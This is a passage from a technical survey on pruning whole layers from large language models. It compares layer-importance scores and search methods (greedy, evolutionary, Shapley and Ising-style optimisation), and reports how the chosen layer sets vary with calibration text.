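Leaving out the outer layers also lowers the correlation. If the correlation over all 32 layers were 0.8 in magnitude, and dropping the four outer ones cut the spread of the cosine scores to a third, the correlation among the other 28 would be only about 0.41, assuming a linear relationship with even scatter. Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the outer layers because they are obviously important and lie far from the rest. The lower correlation is the relevant one for choosing which middle layers to prune, but it doesn't show that cosine scores are nearly useless over the whole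 stack.

Two further choices probably weaken the match. Each correlation pools all ten datasets, although the cosine scores hardly differ between datasets and the accuracy losses differ a lot, so even a perfect ordering within each dataset could give a modest pooled correlation. The two measurements also used different inputs. On the multiple-choice tests, the model saw all the options in the prompt for the cosine scores, but only one option at a time for accuracy. For the datasets without answer options, accuracy meant predicting the last token of each passage, so a long passage contributed a single right or wrong outcome.

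These objections don't account for the largest individual errors. OLMo's layer 16 looked unimportant by cosine, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets and left the model at chance on the harder of the two question sets in ARC, a test of school science. Pythia's layers 17 to 31 all looked nearly irrelevant by cosine, yet removing some of them hurt the model considerably.

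Hinostroza and colleagues take layer 16 as an example of the snowball effect. Its low score and the large loss of accuracy from removing it are consistent with that, but they aren't enough to show that later layers amplify the change. The small change may instead already point in a direction that the output head is sensitive to. Telling these explanations apart requires following the change through the rest of the model.

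### Following a change to the output

Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, do this approximately. They use the Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool that stores one matrix J_l per layer. The matrix holds the average effect of a small change in the residual stream after layer l on the final residual stream. Multiplying a layer's input and output by this matrix before taking the cosine gives

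J-BI_l = 1 − average over tokens of cos(J_l h_(l−1), J_l h_l)

A second version carries both vectors one step further, to the logits. This addresses both ingredients of the theorem, because changes that later layers amplify count for more and changes that never reach the output count for less. In the three-layer example, later layers multiply the first entry by 101 and the classifier ignores the third. The logit version therefore scores layer 2 at 0.99 instead of 0.00005, and layer 1 at 0. Layer 1 can indeed be removed in this example, since the final vector without it is (101, 1, −100) and the answer is still right.

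Lemoi and colleagues removed 8 layers from each of three models without retraining. The table gives average accuracy on up to 18 tasks, followed by perplexity on web text:

| Model (layers) | Intact | Block influence | J-BI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 58.1%, 13.2 | 38.2%, 202 | 44.7%, 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 55.7%, 8.8 | 30.9%, 4,204 | 37.9%, 35.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B (48) | 60.0%, 33.4 | 31.3%, 1,580,000 | 50.6%, 72.5 |

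Removing layers one at a time explains the result for Gemma. Deleting any one of the middle layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28, raised perplexity by up to 20 times. The vectors entering and leaving these layers are similar, so block influence marked some of the layers for removal. J-BI selected later layers instead.

On both Qwen and Llama, the two scores agreed on 6 of the 8 layers to prune, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6. The difference in the other two layers changed accuracy by about 7 points on each model and Llama's perplexity by a factor of 117. Block influence can therefore be right about most layers and still badly damage a model by getting one or two wrong.

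The size of the disturbance at the output can be estimated by dropping the cosine and ranking layers by the length of their update after multiplying by J_l. This did worse than ordinary block influence on all three models, with accuracies between 25.0% and 29.1%. It selected very early layers, at an average depth of 17% of the stack, where removing a single layer can raise perplexity more than a hundredfold. J_l describes the effect of small changes, and deleting an early layer is a large one, so the estimate is probably inaccurate for the same reason as the Taylor score.

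Lemoi and colleagues suggest that Gemma's middle layers may be sensitive because the model mixes attention types, with only every sixth layer attending to the whole text. They offer this as a hypothesis based on one model. They used ready-made Jacobian lenses and did not count the compute needed to fit one, so their method takes little compute only for models that already have a lens.

### The cost of a direct measurement

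Cosine scores every layer in one pass, but accuracy, perplexity and divergence need a separate pass for each layer. Divergence also needs one pass of the full model. Removing 8 of 32 layers greedily takes 228 passes with accuracy or perplexity and 8 with cosine.

Hinostroza and colleagues timed this on LLaMA-3-8B with one NVIDIA L40S GPU, averaging over four calibration sets:

| Score | Time to remove 25% |
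|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.6 minutes |
| Accuracy | 4.6 hours |
| Perplexity | 4.6 hours |
| Output divergence | 4.8 hours |
| Taylor | 10.4 hours |

The choice of text also affects how long selection takes, because longer inputs take longer to run. Selecting layers by accuracy took 7.7 hours on web pages and 1.1 hours on short coding instructions. Removing half the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model would take an estimated 1.1 to 8.5 days on two H100 GPUs.

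These times are for a simple implementation. The deletions are independent, so several GPUs can each test a share of the layers. Deleting layer 20 also doesn't change the output of layers 1 to 19, so the vectors from one full pass can be stored and only the later layers rerun. This would roughly halve the work but requires memory to hold the vectors.

### Does the accuracy score choose better layers?

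Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B without retraining, recomputing each score after every removal. In their main experiment, they chose layers separately for each of eight benchmarks, using the benchmark's training questions to choose the layers and its test questions to measure accuracy. They also tested single models on all eight benchmarks, choosing the layers with either a mixture of the eight training sets or web pages from C4. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight tests, on which the intact model scored 70.0%.

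| Score | Each task's own data | Mixture of all eight | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 50.2% |
| Cosine | 59.5% | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Output divergence | 57.4% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 47.1% | 52.7% |

When layers are scored on each task's own data, scoring by accuracy gives an average 8 points higher than scoring by cosine similarity on LLaMA-3-8B. Accuracy also leads on Mistral-7B, with an average of 67.0% compared with 58.0% for cosine. More than half of the lead on LLaMA-3-8B comes from two benchmarks, BoolQ (yes/no questions) and MMLU (a knowledge test), where it is 18 and 19 points. The lead is 2 points on each of the two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

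Perplexity and output divergence give lower results than cosine in every column, even though both, like the accuracy score, involve deleting each layer and running the shortened model. Direct measurement alone therefore can't explain the 8-point difference. A likelier explanation is that the accuracy score measured the same thing as the final test, on the same kind of questions. The training and test questions are separate, so this is legitimate, and it makes sense for someone who needs a model for one known task. But the first column compares eight models, each tuned to its own benchmark, which favours the score that uses the benchmark's own measure.

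The other columns support that reading. When a single model is used for all eight tests, direct measurement's lead over cosine shrinks to 5 points, even though the calibration data still come from the benchmarks. When the calibration data are web pages, direct measurement falls more than 9 points behind cosine. This may be partly because the score then depends on predicting the last token of 1,500 passages, a coarse measurement that is also a poor match for multiple-choice questions.

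Direct measurement has no consistent advantage in other comparisons either. In the comparison of fine-tuned models by Lu and colleagues, selection by perplexity averaged 45.3%, against 42.9% for block influence. Perplexity was better on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and worse on Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-2B. Removing the last layers did better on average than either method.

Direct measurements can conflict even on the same model. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed 16 of the 32 layers from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the 16 layers that each raised the loss least when removed alone gave a lower loss than removing any 16 consecutive layers. But the resulting model scored 0.5 on Winogrande, chance level for a two-option test, while removing layers 16 to 31 gave 0.595. The accuracy gap persisted during retraining, so they chose to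 remove the consecutive layers. Kim, Yun and colleagues likewise found that perplexity and accuracy often rank the same pruned models differently.

How the score is applied matters about as much as the score itself. When Hinostroza and colleagues scored the layers only once and removed the lowest-scoring quarter together, models pruned by the accuracy score averaged 60.6% across the eight tasks and those pruned by cosine averaged 59.9%, which erased nearly all of the 8-point lead. Cosine and perplexity (55.5%) lost nothing from the simpler procedure, although *BlockPruner* (2024) reports that perplexity works much less well without rescoring. The largest change was on BoolQ, where, with the same accuracy score and training questions, the pruned model answered 84.0% correctly when layers were rescored after each removal and 52.2% when they were all removed at once.

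## Why is the best set not simply the lowest-scoring layers?

Removing the lowest-scoring layers all at once is the right choice only if their separate damages add up. An invented example shows what happens when they don't. A model has three candidate layers, A, B and C, and an engineer must remove two of them. Removing A alone raises the average loss by 0.10, removing B raises it by 0.12, and removing C raises it by 0.15. One-shot selection therefore removes A and B. But suppose that losing both A and B costs an extra 0.08, while the other pairs cost nothing extra:

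| Pair removed | Sum of separate damages | Extra | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

The best pair to remove is A and C, even though C has the worst score of the three layers. The extra 0.08 is an interaction, which is the difference between the damage from removing layers together and the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. An interaction is negative when removing the layers together does less damage than that sum.

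### The Möbius decomposition

Write c(S) for the damage from removing a set of layers S. For two layers, the interaction is

μ(A, B) = c(A, B) − c(A) − c(B) = 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.08

Three layers can also have a joint interaction, which is the damage that remains after subtracting the effects of the single layers and the interactions between pairs. If removing A, B and C together does 0.50 of damage, of which 0.37 comes from the single layers and 0.08 from the interaction between A and B, the three-way interaction is 0.05.

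The Möbius transform does the same for sets of any size:

μ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|R|) × c(R), summed over every subset R of S

Here |S| is the number of layers in S, and the alternating signs prevent double counting. Adding the terms back together recovers the damage exactly:

c(S) = Σ μ(R), summed over every subset R of S

One-shot selection uses only the single-layer terms and treats the interaction terms as zero. The decomposition shows how much error this introduces, but it doesn't shorten the search, because computing every term requires measuring every subset of layers.

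### Measuring every subset

Su and colleagues did measure them, up to a limited budget and mostly with adjacent layers paired into groups:

| Model | Layers | Units | Most units removed | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 groups | 6 | 6,475 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 28 single layers | 3 | 3,682 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17 groups | 6 | 21,777 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 groups | 6 | 14,892 |
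| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20 groups | 4 | 6,195 |

They stored each pruned model's loss on every calibration and test passage, so they could later replay any search method without running a model again. They scored every subset both with and without a repair, and the results below are for removal without repair.

The damage from removing a group of two layers already includes the interaction between them, so working in groups hides that interaction. The search over single layers in Qwen3-1.7B partly addresses this limitation, and it showed the same pattern as the groups.

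Su and colleagues measured the gap between a set's damage and the sum of its members' separate damages, then divided the average gap by the average damage. For A and B in the invented example, this ratio would be 0.08/0.30, or 27%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 7% with two groups removed to 25% with six. It rose from 15% to 31% on Gemma-3-4B and from 21% to 50% on Qwen3-1.7B. Separate scores are therefore a fair guide when removing a few layers from Llama, but a poor one when removing nearly half of Qwen3-1.7B.

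### Critical layers and costly neighbours

Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each model has three to five critical groups, usually the first ones, and no optimal removal set includes any of them. Interactions between critical groups are large and negative because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. If removing either of two groups alone raises the loss by 5, and removing both raises it by 6, the interaction is 6 − (5 + 5) = −4.

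*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) reports a similar result from a different method, removing attention and feed-forward parts one at a time. In Llama3-8B, removing the first attention part or either of the first two feed-forward parts reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Most other removals did little harm.

Among the groups that aren't critical, interactions are mostly positive and are largest between neighbours, so removing two nearby groups does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction fades roughly exponentially with distance. It drops to about 37% of its starting size over 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, and is close to zero beyond about 10 layers. The 2.9 and 6.4 figures are rough because each comes from a curve fitted to only four distances.

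When three groups were removed, interactions between pairs accounted for only 52% to 76% of the gap between the actual damage and the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. Interactions among three or more nearby groups grew as the pruning budget increased.

Su and colleagues tested several explanations for why neighbours interact, and found some support for only one, that nearby layers compute similar things. This held in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, weakly in Qwen3-14B and not at all in Gemma. The interaction remained when they put back each removed group's average update, which counts against the explanation that removing a group pushes the residual stream outside the range later layers were trained on. They also tested whether later layers can compensate for one missing update but not two, but the amount those layers restored hardly predicted the interaction. The shape of the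 loss function didn't explain it either.

The interaction between neighbours is bad news for methods that remove one contiguous block of layers, because such a block contains as many neighbours as possible. From four removed groups upwards, every optimal set consisted of two or three separate stretches. The table shows how much higher perplexity was with the best contiguous block than with the best set of any shape:

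| Groups removed | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 64% | 32% | 0% |
| 4 | 28% | 252% | 34% | 18% |
| 5 | 77% | 512% | 76% | not tested |
| 6 | 588% | 447% | 190% | not tested |

The largest gaps are between models that are both badly damaged. Removing even the best set of six groups raises Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity from 26.5 to 229. The result for Llama with four groups removed is more relevant in practice, since four groups are a quarter of the model. Removing the best set raises perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6, and removing the best contiguous block raises it to about 45.

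One-shot selection has the same problem because the lowest-scoring groups tend to be close together. Removing four groups this way gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma. These results were measured on Wikipedia text without any repair, and repair makes contiguous blocks much more competitive.

### Greedy removal

Greedy selection handles the invented example correctly. It removes A first. With A missing, removing B adds another 0.20 to the damage and removing C adds only 0.15, so it removes C next.

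*SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used version of this search, which scores layers by the shortened model's average loss on 128 passages from WikiText-2. On OPT-6.7B, an older 32-layer model from Meta, one-shot selection with the same loss chose layers 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Greedy selection removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order. The two sets share three layers, an overlap of 0.27. Greedy selection also removed neighbouring layers, 6 and 7, but its later choices were more spread out, and the resulting model had much lower perplexity.

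Removing 20% of the layers without retraining raised perplexity on web text from 7.3 to 12.3 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 5.7 to 7.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. It lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 56.8% for the smaller model and from 76.6% to 70.8% for the larger one. Pruning the 70-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on two A100 GPUs.

Su and colleagues replayed this search against the exhaustive results to check how close it gets to the best set. It found the exact optimum for 13 of the 20 budgets that involved removing at least two units, which is good for a method that tries so few sets. When removing six groups from Gemma, for example, it tries 87 of the 21,777 possible subsets.

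In three of the seven misses, the best set differed only slightly from the greedy one. It kept a group that greedy selection had removed early and removed groups on both sides of it. This can happen when removing the middle one of three neighbouring groups does the least damage. Suppose that removing the middle group does 0.10 damage, removing either of the other two does 0.11, and removing two neighbours adds another 0.08. Greedy selection removes the middle group and then one beside it, for a total of 0.29. Removing the two outer groups would do 0.22.

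Su and colleagues added a step that shifts removed groups along the stack after the greedy search, within the same computing budget. With this step, the search found the optimum every time in 16 of the 20 budgets and sometimes in two more. But on Qwen3-14B with three or four groups removed, no single swap improves the greedy set, so a search would have to change at least two groups at once to improve it.

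### Evolutionary search

Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, start from complete removal sets of the right size and improve them by trial and error. The search first scores a few random sets and keeps the best. It then repeats three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the current set. In each copy, it puts one removed layer back and removes a different one, or occasionally makes two or three such swaps.
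2. It scores the copies on a very small amount of text, discards most of them, and scores the survivors on more text.
3. It compares the last few copies with the current set on a larger sample and keeps the best of them all.

A set's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the pruned and full models. Unlike greedy selection, the search can restore layers it has removed. But it only accepts changes that lower the score, so it can get stuck on a set that no small change improves, even if a better set exists.

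Sieberling and colleagues checked the evolutionary search against an exhaustive search on Llama-3-8B. They removed six pairs of adjacent layers, which can be done in 8,008 ways, and the evolutionary search found the best set after scoring 56 sets. This is one example with a small search space, though, and the number of swaps needed grows with the number of layers.

The search has been proven to find the best set quickly only for linear objectives, where the damage from removing each layer adds up. In that case, the expected number of steps grows with k × (n − k) when k of n layers are removed. Ranking the layers once would also find the best set, so the proof is little evidence of how well the search handles interactions between layers.

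On Mistral-7B, four scoring methods, including block influence and one-shot perplexity, failed entirely once they removed more than 31% of the model. The evolutionary search found working models within minutes even with half the model removed. Some of this advantage may come from the main version's ability to remove attention and feed-forward parts separately, while the other methods delete whole layers.

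One of their examples shows how strong interactions can be. They pruned Llama-3-8B in two ways, with the second removing everything the first did and more. The first raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.5 to 188, but the second raised it only to 24.4. A likely reason is that the extra parts removed in the second did harm once the parts they relied on were missing. No method that adds up positive scores can predict that removing more will help, because adding a layer to the set always raises the total.

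### Sharing out the interactions

Another approach keeps one score per layer but changes the score to include interactions. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. The players here are layers, and v(S) is the model's performance when it keeps only the layers in S. For a model with n layers, the value of layer i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that doesn't contain i

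If we start with no layers and add them one at a time in a random order, we can record how much performance improves when we add layer i. The Shapley value of layer i is the average of this improvement over all possible orders.

If performance is the negative of the loss, a layer's Shapley value is its separate damage plus an equal share of every Möbius interaction term that includes it. In the invented example, A and B each get half of their 0.08 interaction, and each of the three layers gets a third of the 0.05 three-way interaction. The values are then about 0.16 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.17 for C, so pruning the two layers with the lowest values correctly removes A and C.

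Choosing the layers with the lowest Shapley values doesn't always work. If removing A, B and C separately caused damage of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.12 instead, A and B would still have the lowest Shapley values, but removing them together would cause damage of 0.19, while removing A and C would cause 0.17. Splitting an interaction between two layers makes both look worse, even though the best choice may be to remove one and keep the other.

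An exact calculation for 32 layers would need about 4.3 billion pruned models. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number by removing at most four adjacent attention or feed-forward parts at a time. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sliding window that needs 512 subsets, although it uses the values to decide how many weights to zero in each layer rather than which layers to remove. Both shortcuts assume that distant layers hardly interact, and the fading Su and colleagues measured supports this for layers that aren't critical.

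In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of 8,000 versions of a 32-layer model, each with a random set of 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14 layers deleted, on 10 short passages from books. They trained a small network to predict the result from the list of layers kept, then used it in place of the language model to score 80,000 more sets. Finally, they estimated each layer's average contribution and removed the layers that contributed least.

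This took about half an hour on one V100 GPU for LLaMA-2-7B, while measuring the same contributions on the language model itself would take an estimated 160 hours at least. The predictions explained about 94% of the variation in scores for new sets of the same sizes, but only 25% when most of the new sets removed more layers than any set in the training data. The small network therefore has to be trained on sets close in size to the intended budget.

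Ding and colleagues compared the method with SLEB, giving both the same 10 passages. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Layers removed, of 32 | LLaMA-2-7B, greedy | LLaMA-2-7B, Shapley | LLaMA-3-8B, greedy | LLaMA-3-8B, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 58.1 | 38.1 | 126.9 | 304.5 |

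The Shapley method did better in six of the eight comparisons. Its worst result, with 12 layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, was partly specific to WikiText-2. On web text, the same pruned model had a perplexity of 65.9, against 90.0 for greedy selection.

The comparison may be unfair to greedy selection because it used only 10 passages, while Song and colleagues used 128. With so few passages, small errors can decide which layer is removed at each step, whereas the Shapley estimate averages over thousands of sets. The Shapley results also vary with the number of random sets. When Ding and colleagues removed 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B, they tried five numbers of sets between 3,000 and 15,000, and perplexity ranged from 38.1, the figure in the table, to 54.6. Using more sets didn't reliably lower perplexity, but all five results were below the 58.1 of greedy selection.

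### A model borrowed from physics

Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, estimate the interactions between all pairs of layers without removing any. They multiply each layer's updates by a switch α_i, which is 1 in the original model and 0 when the layer is gone. They then measure how the loss responds to small changes in the switches. If x_i is 1 for a removed layer and 0 for a kept one, each removal set gets an energy

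E = Σ_i Σ_j x_i × x_j × H_ij

The terms with i = j estimate the damage from removing each layer alone, and the others estimate interactions between pairs of layers. The task is to find the set of removed layers of a given size with the lowest energy. Physicists study the same kind of problem in Ising glasses, which are models of many small magnets that each point up or down, with every pair affecting the total energy. Each layer corresponds to a magnet, and the magnet's direction represents whether the layer is removed or kept.

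Computing H exactly would be expensive, so Jansen and colleagues approximate it from gradients. With g_i for the gradient of the loss with respect to switch i on one sample, H_ij is the average of g_i × g_j over 2,048 samples. Substituting this into the energy gives

E = average over samples of (sum of g_i over the removed layers)²

A set has low energy if its layers' gradients are small or cancel out on each sample. Suppose layers P and Q both have gradients of 1 and −1 on two samples, while layer R has −1 and 1. Each layer alone has an energy of 1. Removing P and Q gives an energy of 4, but removing P and R gives 0.

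The energy is an average of squares, so it can never be negative. This avoids a problem that Su and colleagues found when they added up measured single and pair terms and ignored the rest. Suppose five critical groups each have a single term of 5, and each of the 10 pairs has an interaction term of −4. The sum is 25 − 40 = −15, which would mean that removing all five groups makes the model far better than the original. The sets that looked best by this sum were 189 to 226,000 times worse than the optimum.

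The energy also has weaknesses. Like the Taylor score, it uses the effect of small changes to predict what happens when a layer is switched off completely. Jansen and colleagues also leave out the first-order term of the expansion, which would be close to zero if training had reached a minimum of the loss. When they included that term for Qwen3-14B with 12 of 40 layers removed, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.8% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. The energy is therefore better treated as a score that works in some cases than as an accurate estimate of the loss.

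Its main advantage is that checking a set takes almost no time. Jansen and colleagues checked all 29 billion ways to remove 8 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B in about two days on an H200 GPU. Tabu search, an approximate solver, found the same best set in seconds. The gradients only have to be computed once, and the same matrix works for every pruning budget.

The benefit appeared mainly at large budgets. The table compares the lowest-energy set with the set chosen by block influence on Llama-3.3-70B, without retraining. The unpruned model scores 82.2% on MMLU and 66.6% on HellaSwag.

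| Layers removed, of 80 | MMLU, block influence | MMLU, lowest energy | HellaSwag, block influence | HellaSwag, lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| 24 | 80.9% | 79.5% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| 32 | 59.3% | 76.6% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 | 54.0% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 34.9% |

The two methods agree on 36 of the 40 layers they remove, an overlap of 0.82, yet the pruned models' MMLU scores differ by 23 points. Neither model solved any of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The lowest-energy set is nearly contiguous and includes every layer from 43 to 79, so accounting for interactions between layers doesn't always produce a scattered set.

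The lowest-energy set doesn't guarantee the best model. When Jansen and colleagues removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it, a higher-energy set beat the lowest-energy set on all six benchmarks. The difference was much larger on Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that mixes several kinds of layer. Removing the two attention layers with the lowest energy reduced its score on a mathematics competition from 89% to zero, while removing another low-energy pair left it at 81%. Jansen and colleagues chose among sets by hand, using benchmark results, so someone using the method should expect to test several.

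### How one near tie can change the whole set

Greedy selection involves no random choices once the calibration text is fixed, but a tiny change in the text can still lead it to a completely different set. In another invented example, the candidates are six adjacent layers, and removing two neighbours costs an extra 0.08. Two samples of text give almost identical damages:

| Layer | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
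|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| Second sample | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.108 |

On the first sample, greedy selection removes layer 22 first. That makes layers 21 and 23 more damaging to remove, so it removes layer 20 next and then layer 24. On the second sample it removes layer 21 first, which makes layers 20 and 22 more damaging to remove, and then removes layers 23 and 25. The two sets have no layers in common, but their total damages are nearly equal, at 0.312 and 0.314. One-shot selection would remove the same layers, 20, 21 and 22, on both samples, but with a much higher damage of 0.466.

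Ding and colleagues report a real case with the same structure. Removing layer 27 alone gave a perplexity of 14.985, and removing layer 10 alone gave 14.992, a difference of only 0.05%. Greedy selection removed layer 27 and then layer 10, for a perplexity of 15.454. The best pair was layers 10 and 11, at 15.428. If a different sample had put layer 10 slightly ahead at the first step, greedy selection would then have removed layer 11 and found the best pair.

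## How much does the chosen set change with the calibration text?

A slightly different calibration text could have reversed the order of layers 27 and 10, which were nearly tied in Ding and colleagues' example. How often such reversals happen depends on how the text changes. An engineer might draw new passages from the same corpus, take more of them, or switch to another kind of text, such as from novels to mathematics.

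These changes have different effects on a layer's score, which has two parts:

measured score_l = s_l(D) + error_l

Here s_l(D) is the score that layer l would get with unlimited text from domain D. Drawing a new sample from the same domain changes only the sampling error in the measured score. This error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n independent passages, so four times as much text halves it. More text from the old domain can't correct for a change of domain, because that changes s_l(D) itself.

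### New draws from the same corpus

The cleanest test of redrawing comes from Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FastJEV*. They worked with OmniJev, a model that answers questions about images by scoring each possible answer. They tested three sizes of it, two with 24 layers and one with 32. To rate a layer, they skipped it, scored the answers again and measured how far the scores had moved relative to one another:

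d_l = rms(centred change in the scores) / rms(centred original scores)

Centring subtracts the average, and rms is the root mean square. If skipping a layer turns the scores (2, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 1), d_l is 0 because every answer's score rises by the same amount. If it turns them into (2, 0, 1), d_l is 1. Ma and colleagues averaged d_l over a sample of questions and skipped the six layers with the lowest averages.

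One test used three non-overlapping samples of 128 questions from OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. The selection was run on 8, 16, 32, 64 and all 128 questions from each sample, making 15 selections per model. For each model, all 15 selections gave the same layers, so eight questions were enough to find the same set as 128. The layers removed were 16 to 21 in the smallest model; 15, 17, 18, 19, 21 and 22 in the middle one; and 21 and 23 to 27 in the largest.

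This was an easy case for several reasons. Each question came with 64 possible answers, so even eight questions produced more than 500 scores. The questions were also all of one type, whereas a web corpus mixes recipes, news and computer code. The model still used all its layers to read the image and the question, and skipped six only while scoring the answers, whereas ordinary depth pruning removes a layer for every token. The result shows that sampling noise can be negligible, but gives little indication of how often that is true of ordinary language models.

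Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, found less agreement, but they were choosing layers for fine-tuning rather than pruning. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Zuo and colleagues wanted to add these matrices only where they would help most, so they looked for the highest-scoring layers instead of the lowest.

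Their score is still close to a removal score. They set the output of a layer's attention part to zero and record how much the probability of the model's preferred token changes. They do the same for the feed-forward part and add the two changes. The table shows the average overlap between the layers chosen on five draws of 30 inputs:

| Model | Layers chosen | Overlap between draws |
|---|---|---|
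| Qwen-3B | 10 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-7B | 16 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-3B | 8 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 0.74 |

With 30 inputs per draw, the overlap of 0.65 means that two draws typically agreed on about 8 of the 10 layers, compared with fewer than 3 expected by chance from Qwen-3B's 36 layers. The overlap was 0.52, or about 7 shared layers, with 10 inputs and 0.69 with 100. Going from 10 to 30 inputs raised the overlap much more than going from 30 to 100. A few layers near the cut-off probably have such similar scores that even 100 inputs can't reliably separate them.

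Two draws of calibration text can agree on the highest-scoring layers and still disagree on the lowest-scoring ones, which pruning removes. But LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so choosing the 16 highest leaves the 16 lowest, and two draws that share s of their 16 highest layers also share s of their 16 lowest. Removing the lowest-scoring half would therefore give the same overlap of 0.74, compared with 0.33 by chance.

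### More passages

Lu and colleagues varied the number of passages they used to score Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed the 8 layers with the lowest block influence, fine-tuned the model and tested it on eight benchmarks:

| Passages | Layers removed | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 | 40% | 51.1 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 13, 19 | 43% | 43.5 |
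| 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 41% | 53.5 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 42% | 50.0 |
| 50 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 13 | 41% | 59.7 |

Pairs of these sets overlap by 0.23 to 0.60, with an average of 0.41, and only layer 3 appears in all five sets. The choice also doesn't appear to settle as the sample grows. The sets from 30 and 50 passages overlap by 0.45, barely above the average.

The five sets contain 14 different layers in total. Sets of 8 layers drawn at random from those 14 would overlap by about 0.40. This comparison is rough because the pool of 14 comes from the sets themselves, but it suggests that block influence narrowed the choice to a region of the model, and that the choice of layers within that region was largely due to chance.

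Each sample size has only one set, so a difference between sets could come from adding passages or from drawing different ones. A second sample of 10 passages might have produced a set as different from the first as the sample of 50 did. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing three separate samples of each size.

On the same model, the set chosen by the Taylor score changed much less. With up to 10 passages, the set was layers 22 to 29. With larger samples, the only change was that layer 20 replaced layer 29, so the two sets had an overlap of 0.78.

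These samples were small, since even 50 passages of up to 128 tokens each contain at most 6,400 tokens. Locality-aware pruning chose the same 7 layers of Llama-3.1-8B in every test, but each test used at least about 16,000 tokens. The method also averages similarities over every pair of layers, which should reduce some of the noise. Block influence might also choose more consistently with that much text, but these two experiments can't show whether the larger samples or the different score made the choice steadier.

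### From novels to mathematics

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ranked the layers of three models by block influence on books (PG19), 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500) and 30 problems from an American mathematics competition (AIME24). Two of the models specialise in long reasoning: Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode, and s1.1-7B, which other researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, is a general-purpose model.

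The table lists the ten layers that each text would remove, starting with the lowest score. Numbering starts at 0.

| Model | Text | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PG19 | 20, 17, 21, 18, 2, 16, 19, 15, 23, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 17, 4, 20, 16, 19, 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME24 | 2, 3, 1, 20, 17, 5, 16, 21, 24, 19 |
| s1.1-7B | PG19 | 16, 17, 15, 14, 18, 13, 12, 11, 20, 23 |
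| s1.1-7B | MATH500 | 2, 16, 15, 5, 17, 14, 13, 12, 4, 1 |
| s1.1-7B | AIME24 | 16, 2, 15, 17, 14, 5, 13, 4, 12, 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PG19 | 25, 27, 26, 24, 28, 23, 22, 29, 20, 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 25, 24, 26, 23, 27, 28, 22, 21, 29, 20 |
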